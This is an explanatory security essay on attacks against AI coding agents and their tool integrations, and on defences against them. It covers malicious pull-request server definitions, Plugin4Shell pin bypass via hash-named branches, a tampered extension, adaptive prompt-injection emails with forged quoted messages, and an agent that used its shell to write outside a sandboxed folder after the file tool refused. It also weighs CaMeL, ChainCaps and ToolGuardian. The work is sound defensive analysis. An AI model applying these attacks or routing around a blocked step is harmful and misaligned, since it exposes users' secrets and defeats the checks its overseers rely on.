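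This created the flaw CVE-2026-47751. If a stranger opened a pull request that added a server definition, the component loaded the stranger's version of the project, read the definition and started the server, according to OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026). The stranger's program could then take any passwords and keys available to the job. The attack also needed someone with sufficient rights, or an automatic rule, to start Claude on that pull request.

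The security company Tenable reported the flaw on 12 February 2026. According to its advisory, *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), an automated reviewer first classed it as a configuration issue. Anthropic reopened the report the next day and confirmed a fix on 24 March. (OSV lists the fixed version as 1.0.74, and Tenable lists it as 1.0.78.) According to Rapid7, the component now replaces the pull request's configuration files with those from the base branch, which the maintainers control. This restores the missing human approval, because a server definition takes effect only after someone with permission to change the base branch has accepted it.

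Adversa AI's report appeared six weeks after Anthropic confirmed the fix but still describes the attack on the official component as working, so Adversa may have tested an older version. The fix covers only that component, and a team that starts Claude Code unattended in some other way also gets no dialog.

Adversa AI advises teams to pin the component to one exact version, which protects them if an attacker hijacks a later release. But teams that had pinned a vulnerable version had to update by hand to get this fix, while those that followed the latest release got it automatically.

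### A trusted folder with a stranger's branch

Kev Breen described the following attack in Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability*, published on 6 August 2026. The maintainer of an open-source project trusts its folder, with good reason. Months later, a stranger offers a bug fix in a pull request. The maintainer switches to the stranger's branch, the copy of the project with the proposed changes, and opens Claude Code to review it. The branch includes a new server definition with the name of a popular testing tool. Claude Code starts that server without asking, and the stranger's command runs even if the maintainer isn't signed in to Claude.

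Breen's demonstration shows that the user's approval of a folder covers servers that didn't exist when the user gave it. Because the server was new, the demonstration doesn't show what happens if someone changes the command of a server that the user approved individually.

Anthropic told Breen that this is how the feature is meant to work. Trust in a folder extends to whatever the user later loads into it, including other branches, as it does in Visual Studio Code. A malicious pull request is therefore "outside the threat model of the trust prompt".

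That answer is hard to reconcile with CVE-2026-47751, in which Anthropic accepted that a server definition in a stranger's pull request shouldn't run. The maintainer at a laptop did trust the folder once and chose to load the branch, but people load a branch to review it, and in Breen's case the program runs before they have read any of it. A difference Breen points out also weakens the comparison with Visual Studio Code. Opening an agent can execute the project's content in a way that opening a file in an editor doesn't.

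Breen proposes that the host record a hash of each configuration file that can start a program. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, and with a modern hash function nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. When the user next opened the agent, the host would recompute the hashes, name any file that had changed and ask for approval. Breen concedes that some users would click through, and that an attacker with access to the machine could alter the stored hashes.

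### Rug pulls

A rug pull is a change to an integration's content or behaviour after a user has approved it. It exploits what programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which somebody changes something after software has checked it but before the software uses it. The gap lasts a fraction of a second in classic cases, but it can last for months with integrations.

The Hacker News' *Malicious VSX Extension "SleepyDuck" Uses Ethereum to Keep Its Command Server Alive* (2025) describes an extension in Open VSX for programmers who write in Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. The extension was harmless when it was published on 31 October 2025, so a review that day would have found nothing wrong. The next day, after 14,000 downloads, an update added malware that checked the attacker's server for new commands every 30 seconds. John Tuckner of Secure Annex, who found it, thinks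 the attacker probably inflated the download count to make the extension rank higher in searches.

Turning off updates altogether would also block security fixes, so many marketplaces and teams use pinning. Somebody reviews one exact version, the marketplace records its hash, and the host is supposed to install only that version until somebody approves another.

### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR published a way around pinning that worked against Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that each agent requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that it had received that version.

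Plugins for these agents come from repositories managed with Git, software that stores every saved state of a project as a commit. Git identifies a commit by a hash, normally written as 40 characters. It also lets people give names to branches, and by default it doesn't forbid a name that looks like a hash. In three of the four agents the attack used this overlap:

1. The attacker gains control of a plugin's repository, either by publishing a useful plugin or by taking over someone else's.
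2. A marketplace reviews a harmless commit and pins its hash.
3. The attacker creates a branch with malicious code, names it with the same 40 characters and makes it the repository's default branch.
4. The agent requests the hash. Git finds a branch with that name and supplies the attacker's code.

Gemini CLI fetched commits in a different way, which an attacker could mislead with a similarly ambiguous name.

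Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, without any action from the user, as Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains. When the marketplace pins a newer commit, each agent downloads the plugin again, so malicious code can reach people who installed it long before.

The remedy is one check after the download, in which the agent compares the commit Git reports with the pin. AIR told the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0. Google had declared Gemini CLI deprecated and planned no fix. Copilot had no fix when AIR published. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports GitHub's response that its platform doesn't allow branches with such names. That is true and protects plugins hosted on GitHub,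 but Copilot can also install plugins from elsewhere, and Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow these names.

AIR's research shows that all four products had the flaw, but it is less clear how many people could have been harmed. AIR writes of millions of affected agents, but an attack also needs a plugin hosted in the right place and an attacker who controls its repository. AIR cites its earlier work as evidence that attackers can gain such control. In that work, a malicious skill AIR created reached more than 26,000 agents, and takeovers of existing repositories affected 925 skills. Those demonstrations were separate from this research. AIR also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a vetted marketplace for agent add-ons.

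Pins also help people find out afterwards what ran. But until version 2.1.277, released the day after AIR's report, Claude Code recorded plugins from the official marketplace without their commit, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog*. It also kept the old commit on record after updating a pinned plugin. Anyone who used that record to check whether a machine had run a bad version could have reached the wrong answer.

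### The tampered Claude Code extension

The SleepyDuck publisher was dishonest, but Anthropic had done nothing wrong when developers received malware under its name on 29 October 2026. Cursor's extension marketplace offered tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension (versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313) from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, affecting up to 5,000 users, according to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026).

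Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes the security company Phorion's analysis of an extension that looked normal but ran malicious code as soon as the editor loaded it. The code added the attacker's key to the list of keys that can log in to the computer, opened a connection to the attacker's server and set itself to restart after a reboot. It also sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or tokens. The remote login failed on most Windows and Mac machines because turning it on requires administrator rights, but the extension still sent its information about the machine.

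Phorion initially named Open VSX as the source, but Cursor's later incident report found that neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's own extension had been compromised, as TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* notes. The attacker had used a stolen credential to place the files directly in the cache that supplies Cursor's marketplace. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* traces that credential back to Fireworks AI, a company that ran models for Cursor. Fireworks exposed an access key that gave access to a store of old agent sessions, some of which contained further credentials.

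The users had approved Anthropic's extension, and the one they received came from the marketplace they had chosen, with the same name and publisher but different contents. Checking the file against a hash would have revealed the change, provided the hash came from Anthropic by a route other than the marketplace. If the marketplace supplied both the file and its hash, an attacker who controlled the marketplace could replace both. Digital signatures address this problem because the publisher signs each release with a private key that the marketplace doesn't hold, and the editor checks the signature.

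Cursor removed the files, rebuilt the marketplace and replaced its credentials. Users who withdrew their approval by uninstalling the extension could still have its startup scripts on their machines, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). Cursor recommended disconnecting affected machines, running a repair script and changing every password and key stored on them.

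### What should the approval record?

Suppose the programmer approves version 2.4.1 of a bug-tracker server. The host could store the server's name, the web address it comes from, its version number or a content hash. The host can hash a local server's program files. It has no access to a remote server's files, so it can only hash what the server sends, such as the tool definitions. The table shows which changes the host would detect if it stored only one of these.

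| Change after approval | Name | Web address | Version | Content hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local: the publisher releases version 2.4.2 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Local: an attacker replaces the files of version 2.4.1 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Local: a dependency changes, but the server's own files don't | No | No | No | Only if the hash covers dependencies |
| Remote: the name now leads to an attacker's server with copied definitions | No | Yes | No | No |
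| Remote: the operator rewrites a tool description | No | No | Only if the operator changes the number | Yes |
| Remote: the operator starts selling the team's bug reports | No | No | No | No |

Checking the name detects no problems in these cases. Checking the hash detects the most, but it misses an attacker's copy of a remote server, which checking the web address detects. A careful host would therefore store both the address and the hash.

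Products companies use today tend to rely on the weaker records. In Claude Code, an administrator can list permitted servers by name, command or web address (Bughiu, 2026, *Fix*). If any entry lists a command, the host ignores all entries that list local servers by name. This is sensible, because any program can use a permitted name, but it can also make a server that worked yesterday disappear without an error message.

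It is better for an approval to record a tool's command than its name, but the program can change while the command stays the same. If the command tells a package runner to fetch the latest release, the approval will cover every release. Breen's proposal has the same weakness because it would hash the file that contains the command. An attacker could get a harmless package approved and then publish a malicious version, and the host would find the configuration file unchanged. Even if the command pins one release, the code that runs can still change if the runner picks new dependencies, as it did at Corelight.

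A hash check also flags harmless changes. Correcting a spelling mistake in a tool description changes the hash, just as adding an instruction to steal a password does. The host could show the user the old and new text side by side, which would work well for a sentence in a description but not for a new program release with thousands of changed lines.

### What a hash can't see

A remote server can change what it does without changing anything the host can hash. Suppose a new owner of the tracker company starts passing each `list_bug_reports` query to an advertiser. The tool keeps its name, description and input schema, and still returns the right reports, so the programmer's host receives exactly the same text as before. Asking users to approve each code change would be impractical even if the operator announced it, because most remote services change their code often, for good reasons.

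The server could also misbehave only sometimes, for one customer or after a certain date, like the tools in the study by Yan and colleagues that behaved well during trial calls. Approving a remote server is therefore a judgement about its operator. The host can still control which data it sends and which rights it grants.

Local servers offer a stronger guarantee, but only if their files contain all the code they run. One of Breen's sample attacks uses a command that downloads a script each time it starts, and the attacker can rewrite that script at any time. A local program that does this is no more predictable than a remote server, even though its hash stays the same.

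### Would asking more often help?

A host could avoid many of these gaps by asking before every call, when the arguments are known and the approval covers only a few seconds. However, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Pipeline Mag's *Claude Code Mods Can Approve Commands Before the Classifier Sees Them* (2026), which is labeled AI-generated, quotes this figure and a controlled study in which human reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 89%.

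The 97% approval rate is weak evidence on its own, because if one command in 500 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8% of all commands. The 13.6% figure is much stronger evidence because it measures how people respond to commands they should refuse. If it held in ordinary use, an attacker who needed one approval would get it about 86% of the time.

Adding human review to the classifier would then help only slightly. The classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands. If people and the classifier make mistakes independently, people would approve 86.4% of those, so about 9.5% of dangerous commands would still get through (0.11 × 0.864). Anthropic used its results to justify switching the default to auto mode, in which the classifier decides. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but Adversa AI, which criticises its dialogs, also expects developers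 to click through a prompt they see dozens of times a week.

This evidence counts against frequent prompts, and Breen's proposal would produce few. Suppose the programmer's agent makes 100 calls a day, 20 days a month, and the approved configuration changes twice a month. Asking about each call would produce 2,000 prompts a month, while asking about each change would produce two. People may well read two unusual prompts more carefully than 2,000 routine ones, especially if each prompt names the changed file, but the study of dangerous commands didn't test this. If people caught malicious changes at the same 13.6% rate, Breen's check would stop only about one attack in seven.

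The decision to approve a tool call can also move from the user to an outside author. On 1 October, Anthropic introduced mods for Claude Code, add-ons that can approve a call before the classifier examines it. Pipeline Mag reports that a mod can even approve calls that the user's own rules forbid, unless a company manages the settings or the user signs in with a Team or Enterprise account. The article infers the danger from the documented features and reports no attack that used them. Still, a developer who installs a mod to avoid interruptions may be giving control of every later approval to its author and to whoever writes the next update.

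## Limits enforced outside the model

Some designers put limits in ordinary software, which blocks a forbidden action whatever led the model to request it. They do this to try to avoid relying on the user's judgement, as approval prompts do, or on the model's, as agents that run without prompts do.

### The argument

The case for such limits has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models sometimes follow text that an attacker has planted.
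2. An attacker who fails can usually try again.
3. Nobody can undo some of the actions that agents take.
4. Therefore the model's judgement shouldn't decide whether an agent is able to take those actions.

The conclusion also needs an assumption that usually goes unstated, namely that software can enforce a limit and still leave the agent useful.

Retrying is cheap wherever strangers can write, and it raised attackers' success rates even against the most resistant models.

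Only some of an agent's actions are impossible to undo. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare coding agents with operating systems and note that one task often mixes reversible steps, such as writing a file, with irreversible ones, such as sending an email. They propose a log that records each step before it runs, so that software can reverse what is reversible, as databases do. They list even the definition of "rollback" as an open problem for effects that have already left the machine. The argument for limits outside the model is therefore strongest for emails, payments and leaked secrets. If the agent edits a project under version control, an occasional mistake does little harm, and relying on the model may be reasonable.

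### Will models always fall for it?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) supports the premise about planted text with an experiment and a theorem, though neither establishes the "always" in the title.

The experiment used an email assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked for something like a summary of the inbox and hadn't authorised the assistant to send anything. Another copy of the model, acting as the attacker, wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a reply anyway, and revised them after each failure. The attacker had three series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, whereas emails written without feedback from earlier attempts had worked 0.67% of the time.

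The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message below the new email, in which the user seemed to mention that the assistant handles such replies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also sent the best emails unchanged to other models. These emails worked on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6% of cases, on GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and on GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

The set-up favoured the attacker. The assistant's instructions told it to send email without asking the user whenever this seemed appropriate, and the attacking model could read those instructions. Any email sent counted as a success, and most of the requests were for routine confirmations. An assistant that sends these might still refuse to email a password file.

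The theorem is about claims that the agent can't check. Suppose an email says that the department head has approved a refund. The email could be genuine, or an attacker could have written an identical one, and everything the agent can observe is the same in both cases. The agent therefore pays with the same probability *p* in both. It pays the attacker with probability *p* and refuses the genuine claim with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. For example, an agent that pays 20% of the time refuses 80% of genuine refunds.

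Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that this holds only if such a pair of situations exists, and that they haven't proved one exists in every deployment. A trusted check that reveals the difference, such as looking at the approval records, removes the problem for that pair. They support "always" with an informal argument that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them.

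The theorem applies to anything that decides on the same information, including a person or a firewall, so moving the decision out of the model doesn't escape the trade-off. But outside software can set *p* to zero for a particular action and keep it there. The experiment suggests that models can't do this reliably, since better wording alone took the assistant from almost never sending to nearly always sending.

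Newer models resist attacks better. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026). Without any added defence, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. But the attacks came from a fixed set, and the researchers warn against reading the zero as general immunity. Sonnet 4.6 had also looked nearly immune until the attacker could adapt, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian didn't test Fable 5 or GPT-5.5. There is still good evidence that models sometimes follow planted text. As the success rate falls, though, the case for limits outside the model depends more on retries and on how much harm a single failure would do.

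### Hints and contracts

To limit a tool sensibly, a host needs to know what the tool does. Since March 2025, an MCP server has been able to describe each tool with four true-or-false annotations:

| Field | Meaning when true | Default | What a host might do if the server reports the opposite of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
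| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, rather than only add to it | True | Skip the warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | False | Retry after an error |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | True | Examine the output less closely |

If a server provides no annotations, the host should default to caution and assume that the tool may change or destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

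The Model Context Protocol's maintainers explain that a server can annotate a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. When they reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. The project compromised by calling all the annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

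The default hints already assume the worst, so a server that changes any of them gives the host a reason to be less careful. A dishonest server benefits from making these changes. A host that ignores an unknown server's hints may show more prompts, but it loses no protection.

The maintainers distinguish hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which are enforced. If the programmer's weather server sets `openWorldHint` to false, the programmer can't conclude that the server contacts nobody. A firewall that lets the server reach only the forecasting agency restricts it whatever it declares. The maintainers recommend this kind of control for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data. Hints are more useful inside a company that runs its own servers, where an administrator has other reasons to believe them.

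### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox can be a contract in this sense, but only if every route to a resource passes through it. Li and colleagues tested this in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file-writing tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but its shell tool, which runs commands, did not when the permission mode let commands through. In all five runs with a real model, the agent used the shell to write the file outside the folder, in four of them after the file-writing tool had blocked it. The agent did this to finish its task, with no attacker involved.

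Network access had the same gap. The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which machine they were contacting, but a shell command could reach a machine on the internal network in all three products. A check inside one tool is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on the whole process. In its default mode, Codex CLI limits file access for the whole process, and the operating system's kernel enforces that limit on shell commands too.

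Having a second model review each action doesn't solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues made the review fail in ten tests, the reviewing models in Claude Code and Codex blocked the action every time, which is the safe outcome. But both models read text that the agent controls, so the protection still depends on a model's judgement of text that may be hostile.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) treat the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted user, whose mistakes must not endanger the rest of the machine. They tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers, and on three similar agents. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three tries. The table shows the attacks that a sandbox or network filter should stop.

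| Agent | Successful attacks on files, settings and secrets (of 5) | Agent fetched any web address | Agent messaged an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw (no sandbox by default) | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| IronClaw | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| NemoClaw | 1 | No | Yes |
| Nanobot (sandbox switched on) | 0 | Yes | Yes |

NemoClaw runs the entire agent in a container and filters its traffic. IronClaw sandboxes individual tools, but not those it reaches through an MCP server, so it leaves out many of the integrations that most need sandboxing.

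All four agents could send messages to people they had no reason to contact. A filter that checks only which service the agent connects to can't prevent this, because the agent needs the same messaging service to answer its user. The filter would have to check the recipient too.

Pirch and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks the agents completed, so their results don't show how much the protection interferes with ordinary work. Anyone using a sandbox must also still trust the kernel and container software, whoever writes the list of permitted files and addresses, and the operator of every address on the list.

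### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design and extend it. Suppose the programmer asks the agent to read the latest customer email and file the complaint in the bug tracker. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

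1. A planning model receives the request and the tool descriptions, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the complaint and files a report.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the email's contents, the interpreter passes the email to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, here the text of the complaint.
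4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it can check these labels against a policy and refuse the call.

If the email contains an instruction to delete all other reports, that text may end up in the new bug report, but the agent won't delete anything because the program has no step that deletes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes this guarantee in a small programming language, where changes to data labelled untrusted can't affect any value that tests as trusted.

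An attacker can still change the values the program uses. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the program reads a channel's messages, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in them, and sends the time of a meeting to that address. Someone who can post in the channel could supply a false address. A policy that recipients must come from a trusted source prevents this, but it also blocks the message when the address is correct.

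Untrusted data can also influence the order of events if the plan allows it. For example, if a program pages an engineer when a report is urgent and otherwise does nothing, a stranger can trigger a page by writing an urgent-sounding report, but can't trigger an action that isn't in the program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. They used no policies, so their results measure only the effect of separating the plan from the data. The table gives the attack success rates.

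| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all used the connection between agents. In a separate demonstration, the researchers asked a system to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent fetched the records from a database, had them summarised and put the summary into its instruction to a messaging agent. That instruction also included an attacker's sentence from the database. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole instruction as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension of CaMeL, passes data between agents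 separately from instructions, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

The protection makes agents worse at their work. On a benchmark of 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the planner has to write its program before seeing any tool's output. The researchers had to add the exact format of each tool's results to the descriptions to get reasonable performance.

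With GPT-5.5, CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks and prevented no attacks in the test. Whether it is still worth using depends on attacks the test didn't include. A company whose agent only drafts release notes could reasonably go without CaMeL, while one whose agent makes payments might accept an even larger drop in completed tasks.

Policies can also block harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 97 such tasks under CaMeL with its policies on. It completed 49, and the policies blocked at least 17. Many of the other failures came from poor plans, which a stronger model would improve. CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL, checks a plan before the interpreter runs it, so it can reject some forbidden plans before any tool call and request another from the planner.

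CaMeL limits an agent's usefulness least when the agent's plan doesn't depend on what it reads. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports a test in which a small Llama model summarised web pages. CaMeL stopped all 210 attempts to steal a secret, and 9 of 10 summaries of clean pages were adequate. CaMeL is much harder to use for debugging, because the agent's next step should depend on the error it has just read.

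CaMeL's users still have to trust the interpreter, the labels, the policies and the tool descriptions. The planner treats those descriptions as trusted text, so a poisoned description could add a harmful step to the plan. CaMeL protects against malicious results from legitimate tools much better than against a malicious server.

### Rights that can only shrink

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses leaks in which each call is permitted. For example, an agent might summarise a salary spreadsheet that it is allowed to read, then email the summary to a distribution list.

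ChainCaps is a proxy that sits between the agent and its MCP servers. It attaches a set of rights to every value, which specifies where that value may still go. If a tool *t* turns the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the proxy calculates the output's rights *B*(*y*) as

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

Here Pass(*t*) is the largest set of rights that the tool's output may have, and ∩ keeps only the rights found in every set. Before a call that sends or changes something, the proxy checks that every value the call's arguments derive from has the necessary right. An intersection never adds rights, so the output can't have a right that one of its sources lacked, however many tools the agent chains together.

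The proxy can't determine which parts of the context led the model to write a particular argument, so it keeps one set of rights for the whole context and shrinks that set whenever new material comes in.

Suppose the programmer asks the agent to read a private price list in euros, look up the exchange rate and message the dollar prices to a colleague. Data can carry four rights: `user` (show to the programmer), `team` (message to a colleague), `rates` (send to the exchange-rate site) and `outside` (message to anyone else). The programmer's request and the site's answers carry all four, but the price list lacks `outside`. To keep the example simple, every tool passes on all the rights it receives.

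The exchange-rate site has been hacked, and its answer includes an instruction to send the price list to a stranger.

| Call | Right needed | Context's rights before the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the price list | None | {`user`, `team`, `rates`, `outside`} | Allow |
| Ask the site for the rate | `rates` | {`user`, `team`, `rates`} | Allow |
| Message the list to the stranger | `outside` | {`user`, `team`, `rates`} | Refuse |
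| Message the dollar prices to the colleague | `team` | {`user`, `team`, `rates`} | Allow |

Reading the list removes the `outside` right from the context. The site's answer carries that right but can't restore it, because combining the two keeps only the rights they share: {`user`, `team`, `rates`} ∩ {`user`, `team`, `rates`, `outside`} = {`user`, `team`, `rates`}. The proxy therefore blocks the message to the stranger without having to recognise the injection, even if the model follows the injected instructions completely.

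The rule has two gaps even here. Because the list includes `rates`, the agent could put a secret price into its query to the hacked site. The site could also return a false exchange rate, and the colleague would then receive the wrong prices. ChainCaps would allow this because it limits where data can go and doesn't check whether the data is correct.

Suppose there is no attack, and in the same session the programmer asks the agent to email a customer the office's opening hours. The message needs `outside`, which the context lost when the agent read the price list, so the proxy blocks it even though it contains no prices. Starting a new session for each task would fix this, but it wouldn't help when a customer asks for one price from the list. In that case ChainCaps, like provenance tracking, needs an exception, which has to be signed and works once, for one particular message.

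Jiang and colleagues tested the proxy on 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, with three runs for each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Without ChainCaps, attacks succeeded 25–68% of the time, depending on the model. With it, the rate was 0–4.8%, and the agents completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. But the proxy wrongly blocked 45% of a harder set of harmless tasks, or 20% when it reset the context's rights between tasks.

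Someone has to write a manifest specifying these rights for each tool, and the quality of the manifests mattered more than the choice of model. In a separate test, manifests written by experts blocked every attack without blocking any harmless tasks. Manifests written with a checklist blocked 90.9% of attacks. Naive ones blocked only 27.3% and let the agent complete just half of the harmless tasks.

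The guarantee also requires that servers be honest and that every data transfer pass through the proxy. Most of the remaining successful attacks bypassed the proxy, for instance by writing a script that sent the data later. This is a serious gap for a coding agent with an unrestricted shell, and closing it requires a sandbox underneath the proxy.

### Rules written in advance

A policy can also depend on what a tool does. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) collects evidence about each tool from its description, the requests it makes to the operating system, its behaviour in a mock environment and, where available, its source code. It converts this evidence into simple facts, such as "this tool reads database records". A logic program then applies written rules to these facts, once when deciding whether to admit the tool and again at each call.

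In one ToolGuardian example, a database tool and a tool for updating GitHub projects both pass the admission check, and the task allows each call on its own. ToolGuardian still blocks the sequence, because a rule forbids sending anything to an outside service after reading sensitive records unless someone has declared that flow safe.

The researchers tested the admission check on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants with the same descriptions. Without source code, it rejected six of the malicious tools and restricted the other two. It rejected none of the harmless tools but restricted all eight. With source code, it rejected seven malicious tools but also two harmless ones. One of those two was a terminal-control tool, which has powerful functions because administrators need them.

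When checking calls, ToolGuardian made the right decision in all 20 scenarios, but Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules, which makes the score less impressive. Their tests with rules removed are more informative. A conventional program with the same facts also scored 20 out of 20, but it missed four dangerous sequences once the researchers removed its rules about combinations. A language model got all 20 scenarios right with the full rules and only 15 without them. On this small test, having explicit rules mattered more than what applied them, although an attacker might persuade a model that applies rules to make the wrong decision.

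The study classified prepared scenarios and didn't measure how many tasks a working agent would finish. Its method also relies on complete evidence, but a tool that misbehaves only after a certain date can pass the mock run, and a remote server's operator may not share the source code.

Each check also needs a profile specifying whether the task permits network access or file changes. The researchers wrote these profiles themselves. For a request like "fix the crash", somebody would have to work out the permissions first. Leaving that to the agent's own model would be circular, as Mellafe Zuvic argues.

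### When the approval is in the email

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that designs such as CaMeL block useful work. If an email correctly says that the department head has approved a refund, an agent that isolates itself from the email's contents will ignore the approval.

CaMeL's plans may contain branches, so the planner could write a program that pays a refund if the quarantined model reports an approval in an email. The agent would then honour genuine approvals, but it would also pay anyone who could forge one. Alternatively, the program could look up the refund in the company's finance system and pay only if the record there shows an approval. The email might prompt the lookup, but its wording couldn't change the result.

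The second plan works only if the company keeps such records and the attacker can't write to them. The theorem applies to a company without such records. It can have someone ask the department head about each refund, which delays the genuine ones, or it can decide which of the two errors it would rather make.

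## Who is responsible when a trusted tool misbehaves

Someone has to build limits outside the model, but many vendors respond to reports of flaws by saying that this isn't their job. They usually argue that harm from a server the user configured isn't a vulnerability, because the documentation calls configured servers trusted. The most public dispute about this argument began in April 2026 and concerns how hosts start local servers.

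### Commands that start local servers

A host starts a local server by running a command, and most developers leave this to one of MCP's official SDKs. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the SDK runs whatever command it receives. If the command starts an MCP server, the host gets a connection. If it does something else, such as deleting files, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run.

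This does no harm when the developer writes the command into the program. OX Security looked for products in which somebody else could supply it, and found four routes:

- **Settings pages:** Many tools for building agents let people add MCP servers through a web page. Anyone who can use the page can run a command on the machine behind it. IBM's LangFlow didn't even require a login, and the researchers found 915 copies of it on the public internet.
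- **Weak filters:** Flowise and Upsonic accepted only certain commands, including the package runner npx. But npx has an option that runs any other command.
- **Hidden options:** The web pages of Letta AI and DocsGPT offered only remote servers, while the software behind them still accepted local ones. The researchers edited a web request to add a local server.
- **Prompt injection:** A malicious website got the agent in Windsurf, a code editor, to add a server to the settings file. The command ran without the user's approval.

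OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists 12 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). The table combines this list with the patch status from the company's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. "Reported" means OX Security listed no fix.

| Product | CVE | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Settings page, or a malicious website the user visits | Reported |
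| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Settings page, after sign-in | Fixed in 1.83.7 |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Settings page | Reported |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Settings page, after sign-in | Affects versions up to 4.10.0 |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Settings page | Reported |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Settings page, after a sign-up open to anyone | Patched |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Web request | Reported |
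| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Settings page | Reported |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Weak filter | Warning added |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Weak filter | Not stated |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Prompt injection | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Hidden option | Patched |

LangFlow and Letta AI have no CVE, though Letta AI has fixed its own website. The researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers, so the problem affects more than test machines.

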